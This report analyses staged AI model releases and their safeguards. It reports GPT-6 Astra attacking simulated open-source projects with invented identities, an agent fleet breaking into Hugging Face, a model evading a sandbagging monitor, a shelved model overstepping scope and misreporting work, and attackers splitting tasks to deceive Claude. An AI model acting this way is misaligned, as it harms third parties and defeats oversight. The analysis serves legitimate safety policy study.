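Anthropic had concluded that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models, so the pause in releases is sensible. It will yield no evidence from public use, but even a small launch would have exposed people to a known weakness without teaching the company much about it.

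In June, Anthropic had dealt with a similar problem by blocking nearly all biology requests and releasing Fable 5 anyway. It may not have had that option this time. If the weak classifiers were the ones for cybersecurity, for example, blocking everything that resembled an attack would also have blocked much of the ordinary programming that customers pay for.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these delays. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day training begins. It adds that the delay was not new, because the company had already disclosed one of "more than a month" in its share prospectus on 26 October. That disclosure makes the training delay more likely to be real, since a false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk.

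The pause in releases is harder to judge because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before the announcement, so customers saw no obvious gap. To let others check the pause, Anthropic could publish the standard its classifiers have to meet and, when it resumes general releases, the test results showing that they have met it.

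## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: access widened in steps

OpenAI launched two of its most capable models of 2026 in steps, days or weeks apart. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners first because the US government asked it to. It gave GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations first and limited the model's strongest cybersecurity functions to vetted testers. Later in the year, the company shelved one model before launch and released another only to security professionals.

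| Model | Launch in 2026 | First customers | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | Partners cleared with the US government | Public release on 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations | Paid ChatGPT plans and the API, planned within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | None | None announced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Some vetted security customers | All approved customers of the same programme, planned within weeks |

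### Who approved Sol's first users

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities before launch, and that the government then asked for a limited preview. Partners could use Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The models were not available in ChatGPT during the preview, according to OpenAI's *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*.

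Press reports put the number of partners at about 20, but that may not be the total. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* attributes the figure to Bloomberg and applies it to partners who had access through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting AI models. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the list was due to grow the following week.

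Accounts differ slightly on who approved the partners. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. According to McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it shared names and the government gave feedback. If OpenAI would have turned away any customer the government objected to, these accounts describe nearly the same process.

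On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order telling federal agencies to set up a framework under which companies could voluntarily let the government use powerful new models for up to 30 days before a broader release. That framework did not exist when Sol was ready, so OpenAI agreed to a temporary arrangement. Sol's preview lasted only 13 days, but it went further than the order in one respect. It gave the government a say in which private companies got the model, which early access for government testers doesn't require.

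Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that the United States was improvising a licensing system. Two weeks earlier, export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, complained that the informal system had no consistent rules. The government published no criteria, so a company it left out could not find out why, and it could not appeal. OpenAI said it did not want this process to become the long-term default either, because it kept useful tools from customers, including people who defend computer networks.

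### What 13 days with partners could reveal

Besides the government's request, OpenAI cited the limits of its safety testing as a reason to release Sol in phases, beginning with the preview. Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets what safeguards a model needs. But OpenAI acknowledged that its benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools.

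The preview partly tested whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work. Classifiers check Sol's answers as it writes them. In higher-risk cases they can pause an answer while a larger model reads the conversation and decides whether to withhold it. A harmless request may therefore be slow even when Sol eventually answers it. Flags can also lead to a review of the account's other conversations.

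Sol's partners were better placed to find these problems than the Glasswing partners, whose model had fewer safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that Sol's partners could use the guarded versions that OpenAI intended to release, as well as versions with relaxed safeguards.

Even a small group can find common false alarms. If 20 organisations each sent 1,000 legitimate requests a day and the safeguards wrongly blocked one in 1,000, they would see 20 false alarms a day between them, or 260 during the preview. But most of these would concern the work those organisations do. Because the preview excluded ChatGPT, OpenAI would have learned little about how often Sol blocked a student's biology homework or a patient's question about a medicine.

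The preview was a much weaker test for attacks. Even if monitoring missed nothing, finding no attacker among 20 organisations would show only that fewer than about 14% of similar organisations would attempt an attack. The partners also differed from the public, because a partner that knew the government had its name had a strong reason not to use Sol for a break-in.

OpenAI looked for attacks mainly by other means. Before the preview, it ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia AI chip, or roughly two weeks on 2,000 of them. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI planned about two more weeks of human testing before the public release. The preview gave OpenAI time to continue that testing while partners used the model.

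*Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's later account of its cyber safeguards, attributes Sol's improved protection to new classifiers and to better coverage of jailbreaks from automated red-teaming. It mentions no attack that a partner found during the 13-day preview and no safeguard that changed because of it. OpenAI may well have adjusted some thresholds to reduce false alarms and not thought it worth reporting. But nothing in the public record suggests that the preview caught an unfamiliar attack.

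### Astra's first stage was inside OpenAI

On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time it had given a model that rating. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

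In expert-supervised tests, Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the browser attack first worked after 29 hours, on a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and that adapting it to the official release took Astra another 12 hours. In tests by the security laboratory Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

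OpenAI had suspected since 7 August that Astra might reach this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company then kept many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure environments.

The first evidence from everyday use came from OpenAI's own staff. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a restricted period of internal use before employees could use Astra more widely as a coding agent. The model first had to pass alignment tests that could block its internal release. OpenAI explicitly credits experience from this limited internal stage with shaping the safeguards for customers, including a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour. The resulting changes mostly concern the model's own conduct, since employees had little reason to attack the safeguards.

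### A few days with selected organisations

OpenAI began releasing Astra externally on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations, with paid ChatGPT plans and the API to follow "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The launch version could review code for security flaws and write patches, but refused more advanced requests such as demonstrating an exploit. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to extend these functions to defenders through Daybreak Blue, part of its trusted-access programme for security work.

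OpenAI thus used a short cap for the whole model and longer-lasting trusted access for its most dangerous functions. Trusted access probably did more to prevent harm. In the running example, a 1% cap that lasts a week has only a 19% chance of revealing the attack, and a cap of a few days has an even lower chance. Trusted access continues to reduce the danger after the cap ends, because it keeps exploit work away from ordinary users.

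The safeguards for ordinary users had also improved. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also made Astra refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered high-risk. In prompt injection tests by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27% for Sol, so a persistent attacker could still sometimes succeed against Astra.

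Astra was harder to monitor in one respect. When testers told the model to underperform secretly and avoid detection, one component of the production monitoring system caught only 2.1% of cases on one benchmark. If it caught real misconduct at that rate, the first incident it detected would be, on average, about the 48th. OpenAI had deliberately made the test difficult, and it found that Astra broke security restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, the result is a reason to put less weight on a few days without a detected incident.

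The system card's change log gives some idea of what OpenAI learned in the first weeks. On 9 September the company added a warning that not having observed failures did not prove Astra was reliable in every setting. It also corrected a health benchmark and added information about new products that month. The September entries include no attack patterns from early customers.

### The AI Security Institute's simulations

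The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined what Astra did when it got stuck on a permitted task. Researchers gave it cybersecurity challenges that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and made it look as if internet access was available by accident. Other models simulated the result of every action, so Astra could not reach a real network.

Gooding reports that Astra nevertheless attacked simulated open-source projects unrelated to its assignment. It tried to slip malicious code into them, sometimes using invented identities or making useful contributions first to gain trust. This is a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts software that other people will later install. Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when its instructions did not address internet use, and in 2 of 500 when they forbade it. The explicit rule prevented most of these attacks, but it only helps if the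 customer thinks to include it.

Astra often considered whether an action was allowed and still went ahead. In runs that AISI selected because they were more likely to cause trouble, the model tried to ask for permission 81% of the time and proceeded after receiving only automated messages 27% of the time.

The system card included these first results at launch, when AISI was already working on follow-up tests. AISI published those on 28 September and found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than previous OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

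The figures therefore describe the model without one of its main protections, and do not measure how likely a customer's Astra is to attack somebody. In the public version, a classifier might block the attack, or the misalignment monitor might stop the task. But the monitor runs alongside the model and does not approve each action in advance, so Astra can do some harm before the monitor intervenes.

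OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. OpenAI set traps based on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had compromised another company's systems during an evaluation. Sol went for the traps in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of violation but not the kind in AISI's test. Skill may also explain some of the difference, because the 29.2% counts completed attacks, and a better hacker will complete more of the attacks it starts.

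Astra also often recognised that it might be in a simulation. If that was why it attacked, the tests are weaker evidence about how it would behave in a real network. AISI warned against relying on this explanation, because other models had mistaken a real environment for a simulation and then taken unauthorised actions. Simulation was still a sensible precaution, because in another cyber evaluation, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled acted against real people and organisations.

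The follow-up was published 25 days after the launch. On OpenAI's timetable, paying customers would have had Astra for weeks by then, so outsiders could not use the new results to judge whether access should widen. OpenAI already knew about the 12% result and could have kept Astra with the selected organisations until the follow-up was ready, a wait of less than four weeks.

A larger group of customers might not have found the fault any sooner. At a rate of 29.2%, nine independent runs of the right test have a 95% chance of producing at least one such attack, but ordinary customers would rarely set up that test, especially with a model that refuses advanced cyber work. OpenAI needed somebody to create that unusual situation and examine what Astra did.

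### One model shelved, another kept for specialists

On the day AISI published its follow-up, OpenAI confirmed it was holding back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope. The model also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

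Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". An agent has to persist through obstacles to be useful, but one that never gives up may treat a security restriction as another obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models, and customers in a small launch might have rated it highly for that, much as users in the GPT-4o test approved of a sycophantic update. Internal tests caught the problem without exposing anyone to it, but Jain's statement gave outsiders no figures for comparing the new model with the Astra already on sale.

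On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is meant to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that some customers of Daybreak Red, the tier for authorised work such as penetration testing, got it first. OpenAI planned to admit all approved Daybreak Red customers over the following weeks, and on the day of the release it gave all of them access to the older GPT-5.6 Cyber.

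The access tiers differed substantially. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in one test of remote attacks, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused them all. Without special instructions, GPT-6 Cyber entered forbidden services in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor.

Testing by Dragos, a company that protects industrial equipment, helped OpenAI refine its safeguards. Dragos tried GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where the model found two unknown flaws in software for managing the devices that trip circuit breakers. Like the Glasswing partners, Dragos had permissive access, so its tests showed what the model could do to a power plant, but not whether a guarded version would refuse to help.

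### What moves a model to the next stage

OpenAI described its general approach in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), which divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from other systems. Employees then use it for practical work before people and organisations outside the company get access. Before the model moves to each new stage, OpenAI evaluates it and its safeguards and requires a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access.

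The most important evidence changes from stage to stage. OpenAI trusts a model's alignment least during training, so it relies more on containment and monitoring. It tests containment by having its strongest models try to escape the sandbox, reach the internet or contact agents they should be isolated from. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the account, explains that employees may then give the model access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. The sandbox no longer keeps the model away from those systems, so evidence that it respects restrictions becomes more important.

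For the research stage, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to document the safety of frontier reinforcement learning runs before continuing them. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that AI companies can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

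OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a board committee oversees them. Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend approving a deployment or ask for more tests or stronger protections. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the company has committed to reassessing safeguards when new evidence appears. AISI's September results are the kind of evidence that should prompt a reassessment.

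These reviews are a stricter basis for widening access than a fixed date. But neither *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* nor *Path to Astra* sets criteria for moving from the first outside users to everyone else. The company could have set a maximum false-alarm rate for Sol, or made Astra's wider release conditional on AISI's follow-up.

### Small groups against wide release

Two IBM employees made different criticisms of Sol's preview on a podcast that IBM summarised. Lauren McHugh Olende pointed out that roughly 20 organisations reportedly had access, most of them undisclosed. Without the names, outsiders can't tell whether the group included hospitals, small software firms or independent researchers, or was mainly large companies with similar needs. She also noted that the voluntary window for government review had shrunk from 90 days to 30.

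Chris Hay preferred the open-source approach of releasing everything, letting everybody find the real problems and then fixing them. Outsiders demonstrated attacks on Atlas within days, which supports his view that wide release exposes problems quickly. His argument is strongest for faults that do little damage and are quick to repair. It is much weaker for a model that can develop attacks on well-protected systems, because somebody may use the first successful jailbreak before OpenAI knows about it.

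OpenAI agreed with part of this criticism. It said it believed in broad access and called the government's process a short-term step that offered the strongest path to a general release within weeks. To compensate for the narrow group of partners, it used automated attackers and outside experts before launch and kept a rapid-response process for jailbreaks found afterwards. This is a reasonable way to deal with attacks, but OpenAI cannot learn from automated attackers which legitimate users the safeguards will frustrate.

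Restrictions on specialist functions can also hinder defenders, because attackers don't have to apply for access. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidise Daybreak for defenders such as water utilities, community banks and open-source maintainers. The money will help those who could not afford access, but it does not give Daybreak Blue users the functions the researchers say they need.

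## Attacks and failures that a capped launch does not show

A capped launch does not show some kinds of harm, no matter how well the laboratory runs it. Attackers may start after the cap is lifted, or split their work across thousands of accounts. Harm can also occur during the laboratory's own tests, before customers have access, or after the laboratory has lost control of the model's weights.

### A spying campaign that came later

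In September 2025 a group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002, attributes it to the Chinese state and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

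The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs, gave them to separate copies of Claude, and presented them as defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting a network to breaking into it. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because it invented some passwords and overstated its findings.

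Anthropic has not said which model Claude Code was running. Its newest at the time was Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August, and Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had been public since 22 May. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September. Logan Graham, head of its Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the detection came within two weeks of the attackers' first confirmed offensive activity, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). MITRE, which catalogues attackers' methods, also dates the campaign to September. The attacks therefore probably began in the first half of that month, when Opus 4.1 was at least four weeks old and the May models were more than three months old.

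A capped launch of 13 days, like GPT-5.6 Sol's, or three weeks, like the first stage of Claude for Chrome, would have ended before the first known attack on any of these models. A 30-day cap on Opus 4.1 would have ended on 4 September, before Anthropic noticed anything. To last until the end of Anthropic's ten-day investigation, a cap would have needed to run for about seven weeks on Opus 4.1 or 18 weeks on the May models.

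A cap can last that long, since DALL·E 2's waiting list lasted almost six months. But a state-backed group can wait for it to end. Graham told the hearing that sophisticated attackers were already preparing for "the next model".

The earlier harm formula also fits GTG-1002 badly, because it assumes many independent attacks that fall in proportion to use, and GTG-1002 was a single organised customer. A cap at 10% of full use would either have kept the group out and prevented all its break-ins, or let it in and prevented few of them. The group had many accounts, which would have improved its chances of getting in. If it had 50 and Anthropic had admitted a random 10% of all accounts, the chance of at least one getting in would have been over 99%.

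When a congressman asked why detection took two weeks, Graham explained that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, broken the attack into pieces that looked harmless and deceived the model about its purpose. Reviewers would have had less other traffic to read in a smaller launch, but all three tricks would still have worked. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the attack's peak, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. A tight limit on each account would have slowed the operation, but might also have made it harder to notice.

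Attackers may also avoid the newest model. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers cyber operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All of them used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. It credits those models' safeguards, though it could also have missed some attacks. Anthropic says that by then GTG-1002's methods had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals.

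In a similar case in biology, a researcher outside the United States, who was hiding their location, used Claude for work on a dangerous form of bird flu. They used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block such work. A laboratory that moves its best reviewers to each new model for the launch window may miss this kind of misuse on its weaker models.

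### Thousands of accounts with one purpose

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Laboratories routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They object when a rival does it secretly, because the rival gets some of the original's abilities without its safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba alone had collected over 151 million between May and July, more than nine times the February total. The table shows campaigns for which Anthropic reported the number of both exchanges and accounts, with averages calculated from its figures.

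| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax combined, reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 in total |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 a day |
| Moonshot, passing its own customers' requests to Claude for ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 a day |
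| Zhipu, extracting Claude's reasoning for ten days in June 2026 | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 a day |
| Alibaba at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 a day |

A cap per account would hardly have affected Moonshot. Many office workers send a chatbot more than six requests a day, so any cap low enough to stop Moonshot would have made Claude useless to them.

Alibaba's accounts were much busier. A cap of 100 exchanges a day per account would have cut its peak by almost 90%, but only until it opened more accounts. It would have needed about 30,000 to maintain the same volume, which would have cost more but was probably achievable. Anthropic found one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks replace the accounts that Anthropic bans. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba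 was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

Limiting the number of accounts admitted has the same weakness if the laboratory doesn't check who owns them. If it admitted a random 5% of accounts, a network of 20,000 accounts would have about 1,000 admitted. At 100 exchanges a day each, those accounts could still collect three million exchanges in a month.

Unlike GTG-1002, distillers may well appear during the launch window. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A capped launch would therefore have included the attack from the first day, but Anthropic would have had to link the accounts to see it. A typical prompt asking for a careful, data-driven analysis is harmless by itself. It becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of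 variations, especially if they share payment methods and send their requests at synchronized times.

Vetting customers seems to work better than limiting how much they can use a model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which are not open to the public. It can also require users of its other models to prove their identity when it suspects resale or access from an unsupported country.

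Vetting has limits too, because an approved customer's login can be stolen. In break-ins that Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters, criminals stole companies' keys to AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Many people can also share one account. One account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In about an hour, one of those customers used Claude Opus 5 to write a grant application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox.

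Attackers can also split a job between AI companies. In April 2026 a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, and these characters talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Another company's model suggested replies for the real people the studio had hired to make the apps look authentic, and a third model made profile pictures. No single conversation with Claude revealed the fraud, because the instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Even a laboratory that linked all its own accounts would have seen only part of the scheme.

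The distillation figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China. But other American developers have made similar complaints. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' answers. These complaints support the claim that large-scale copying happens, but they don't confirm Anthropic's exact counts.

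### The Hugging Face break-in

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack.

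Limits on customers could not have prevented this, because the agents were running without any customer involved. Delaying a launch may increase this kind of risk if the laboratory spends the extra time running more tests.

The limits that matter here apply to the laboratory itself, such as how many agents it runs at once, which networks they can reach and how quickly staff can stop them. The laboratory can still work in stages, as OpenAI did when it restricted its employees' early use of GPT-6 Astra. A laboratory could start a risky evaluation with ten agents and read what they did before running 1,200.

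### Stable Diffusion and the limits of a hosted trial

The weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked in 2022, 12 days into its hosted stage. Solaiman concludes from this that a developer has to guard the weights during a staged release. A cap on the hosted service does not control copies outside it.

Stability AI might not have learned much more if the hosted stage had lasted as planned. After the open release in August, people used versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without their consent, including images of children. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the company's beta testing reportedly did not include red-teaming for this kind of abuse. The company supplied a filter for sexual images, but anyone who downloaded the model could easily switch it off. A hosted trial shows how a model behaves with its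 filters on, but users can choose to remove those filters once the weights are public.

Early abuse mostly targeted celebrities. DreamBooth, a tool released in September, made the abuse worse. It could teach the model what a particular person looked like from three to five photographs, so anybody with a few pictures online became a possible target. A hosted trial in August could not have revealed how people would use a tool that did not yet exist. The developer could have learned something by modifying the model itself before the release, as Middlebury's researchers did with GPT-2.

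OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers in the same period. Researchers got past some of its safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. OpenAI had also removed sexual content from the training data, so hosting wasn't the only difference.

Training data and built-in safeguards may explain some of the differences between open video models too. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular families of these models on Civitai, a site where people share modified versions, and on an archive of it. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 41% of the results for ordinary content but 62% of those for sexual content. Mochi 1 had 14% of the ordinary results and less than 1% of the sexual ones. These counts cover sexual content in general, so they are only a rough guide to abuse. The differences may also arise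 because some models produce better pictures of people.

The study does not compare staged with unstaged releases, so it can't show that a longer hosted trial would have helped. It mainly supports filtering the training data and building safeguards into the weights, where users can't remove them as easily as a separate filter. A developer that does stage an open release should test the model without its filters and after further training, because some users will make those changes. It should also set its strictest exit criteria for the last step, which is the only one it can't reverse.

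Distillation weakens this distinction between hosted and open models. If a rival trains a model on Claude's answers and publishes the weights, Anthropic cannot withdraw that model, even if it withdraws Claude.

### Defenders who have to wait

Caps also hold back people who would use the model to protect themselves. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified alongside Graham, cited Verizon figures showing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Attackers could start exploiting known flaws on a large scale in a median of five days. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, argued that defenders far outnumber attackers but need the same automation.

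How much waiting for access harms defenders depends on which models attackers can already use. If no other model is as capable, the cap limits attackers and defenders alike, and defenders lose only the chance to start repairs early. But if attackers can get similar help from a rival laboratory's model, the cap mostly restricts people who follow the rules.

The usual response is to give defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Verizon's figures suggest that after a two-week preview, most organisations would still be exposed when the model became public, even if a partner found a serious flaw and the supplier issued a fix on the first day. The two months or so between Mythos Preview and Fable 5 gave organisations a more realistic chance to install fixes.

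Early access also tends to go to large organisations. Graham said that Anthropic had deployed its models with a large fraction of the world's biggest cybersecurity companies. Those companies can protect many smaller customers, but Coates warned that hospitals, schools and small businesses often rely on slow, manual processes. Graham suggested that the government identify which critical infrastructure needs defending. A laboratory could then offer early access to water companies and hospitals that are not already its customers.

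### Chosen partners and excluded users

A partner that gets a better coding model two months early can use it to improve its products as well as its security. Solaiman warns that power becomes more concentrated when developers decide who gets access, and that the people most affected by AI rarely work at large technology companies. A laboratory can reduce the partner's advantage by allowing early access only for defensive work and publishing how it chose its partners. The restriction to defensive work is hard to enforce, because finding a flaw in a program and improving the program involve much of the same work.

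Some excluded users will turn to resellers, who may keep copies of their conversations and sell them. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought such records to train its models, and that MiniMax secretly set up its own reseller, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Much of this trade exists because Anthropic does not serve China, but a long cap on a popular model would give resellers more customers elsewhere. A cap of a few weeks would give them much less time to profit.

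### Rivals who release first

At the hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell said that "if we slow down, everyone else is going to keep going". Capping a launch does put a laboratory at a disadvantage to its competitors, and Amodei thinks this happened to Anthropic when it held Mythos back.

Capping a launch puts a laboratory at less of a competitive disadvantage than it seems to, because a wide release also helps rivals catch up through distillation, which means training their own models on the released model's outputs. MiniMax began copying Anthropic's new model within a day of its release, but Anthropic saw no attempts to copy the restricted Mythos models. A cap with proper vetting can therefore protect part of a laboratory's lead, though not against a rival that develops a similar model independently.

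The harm to safety is harder to avoid, because attackers can use whichever model has the weakest safeguards. Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory that Anthropic accuses of distillation, tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities and gave up when the safeguards hindered it. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those to be weaker.

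Common rules for all developers would make switching less useful and keep careful laboratories from losing customers to careless ones. Graham asked Congress to give government testing of new models a legal basis and to create better channels for sharing information about misuse. Coates also wanted clear rules, but warned that differing state laws could slow defenders down. When another congressman asked whether the country needed baseline standards, Hansen pointed to a voluntary framework Google had published.

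Rules that covered only new launches would not have applied to half of Zhipu's solution, because Opus 4.6 was an older model. Anthropic could have strengthened Opus 4.6, its own model, without waiting for a law or for a rival to act.

American rules would not bind laboratories in China. Graham argued that GTG-1002 had used an American model because it was the best available, and that this choice allowed Anthropic to detect the group and warn the government. If such a group could run an equally good model on its own computers, no laboratory could see what it was doing.
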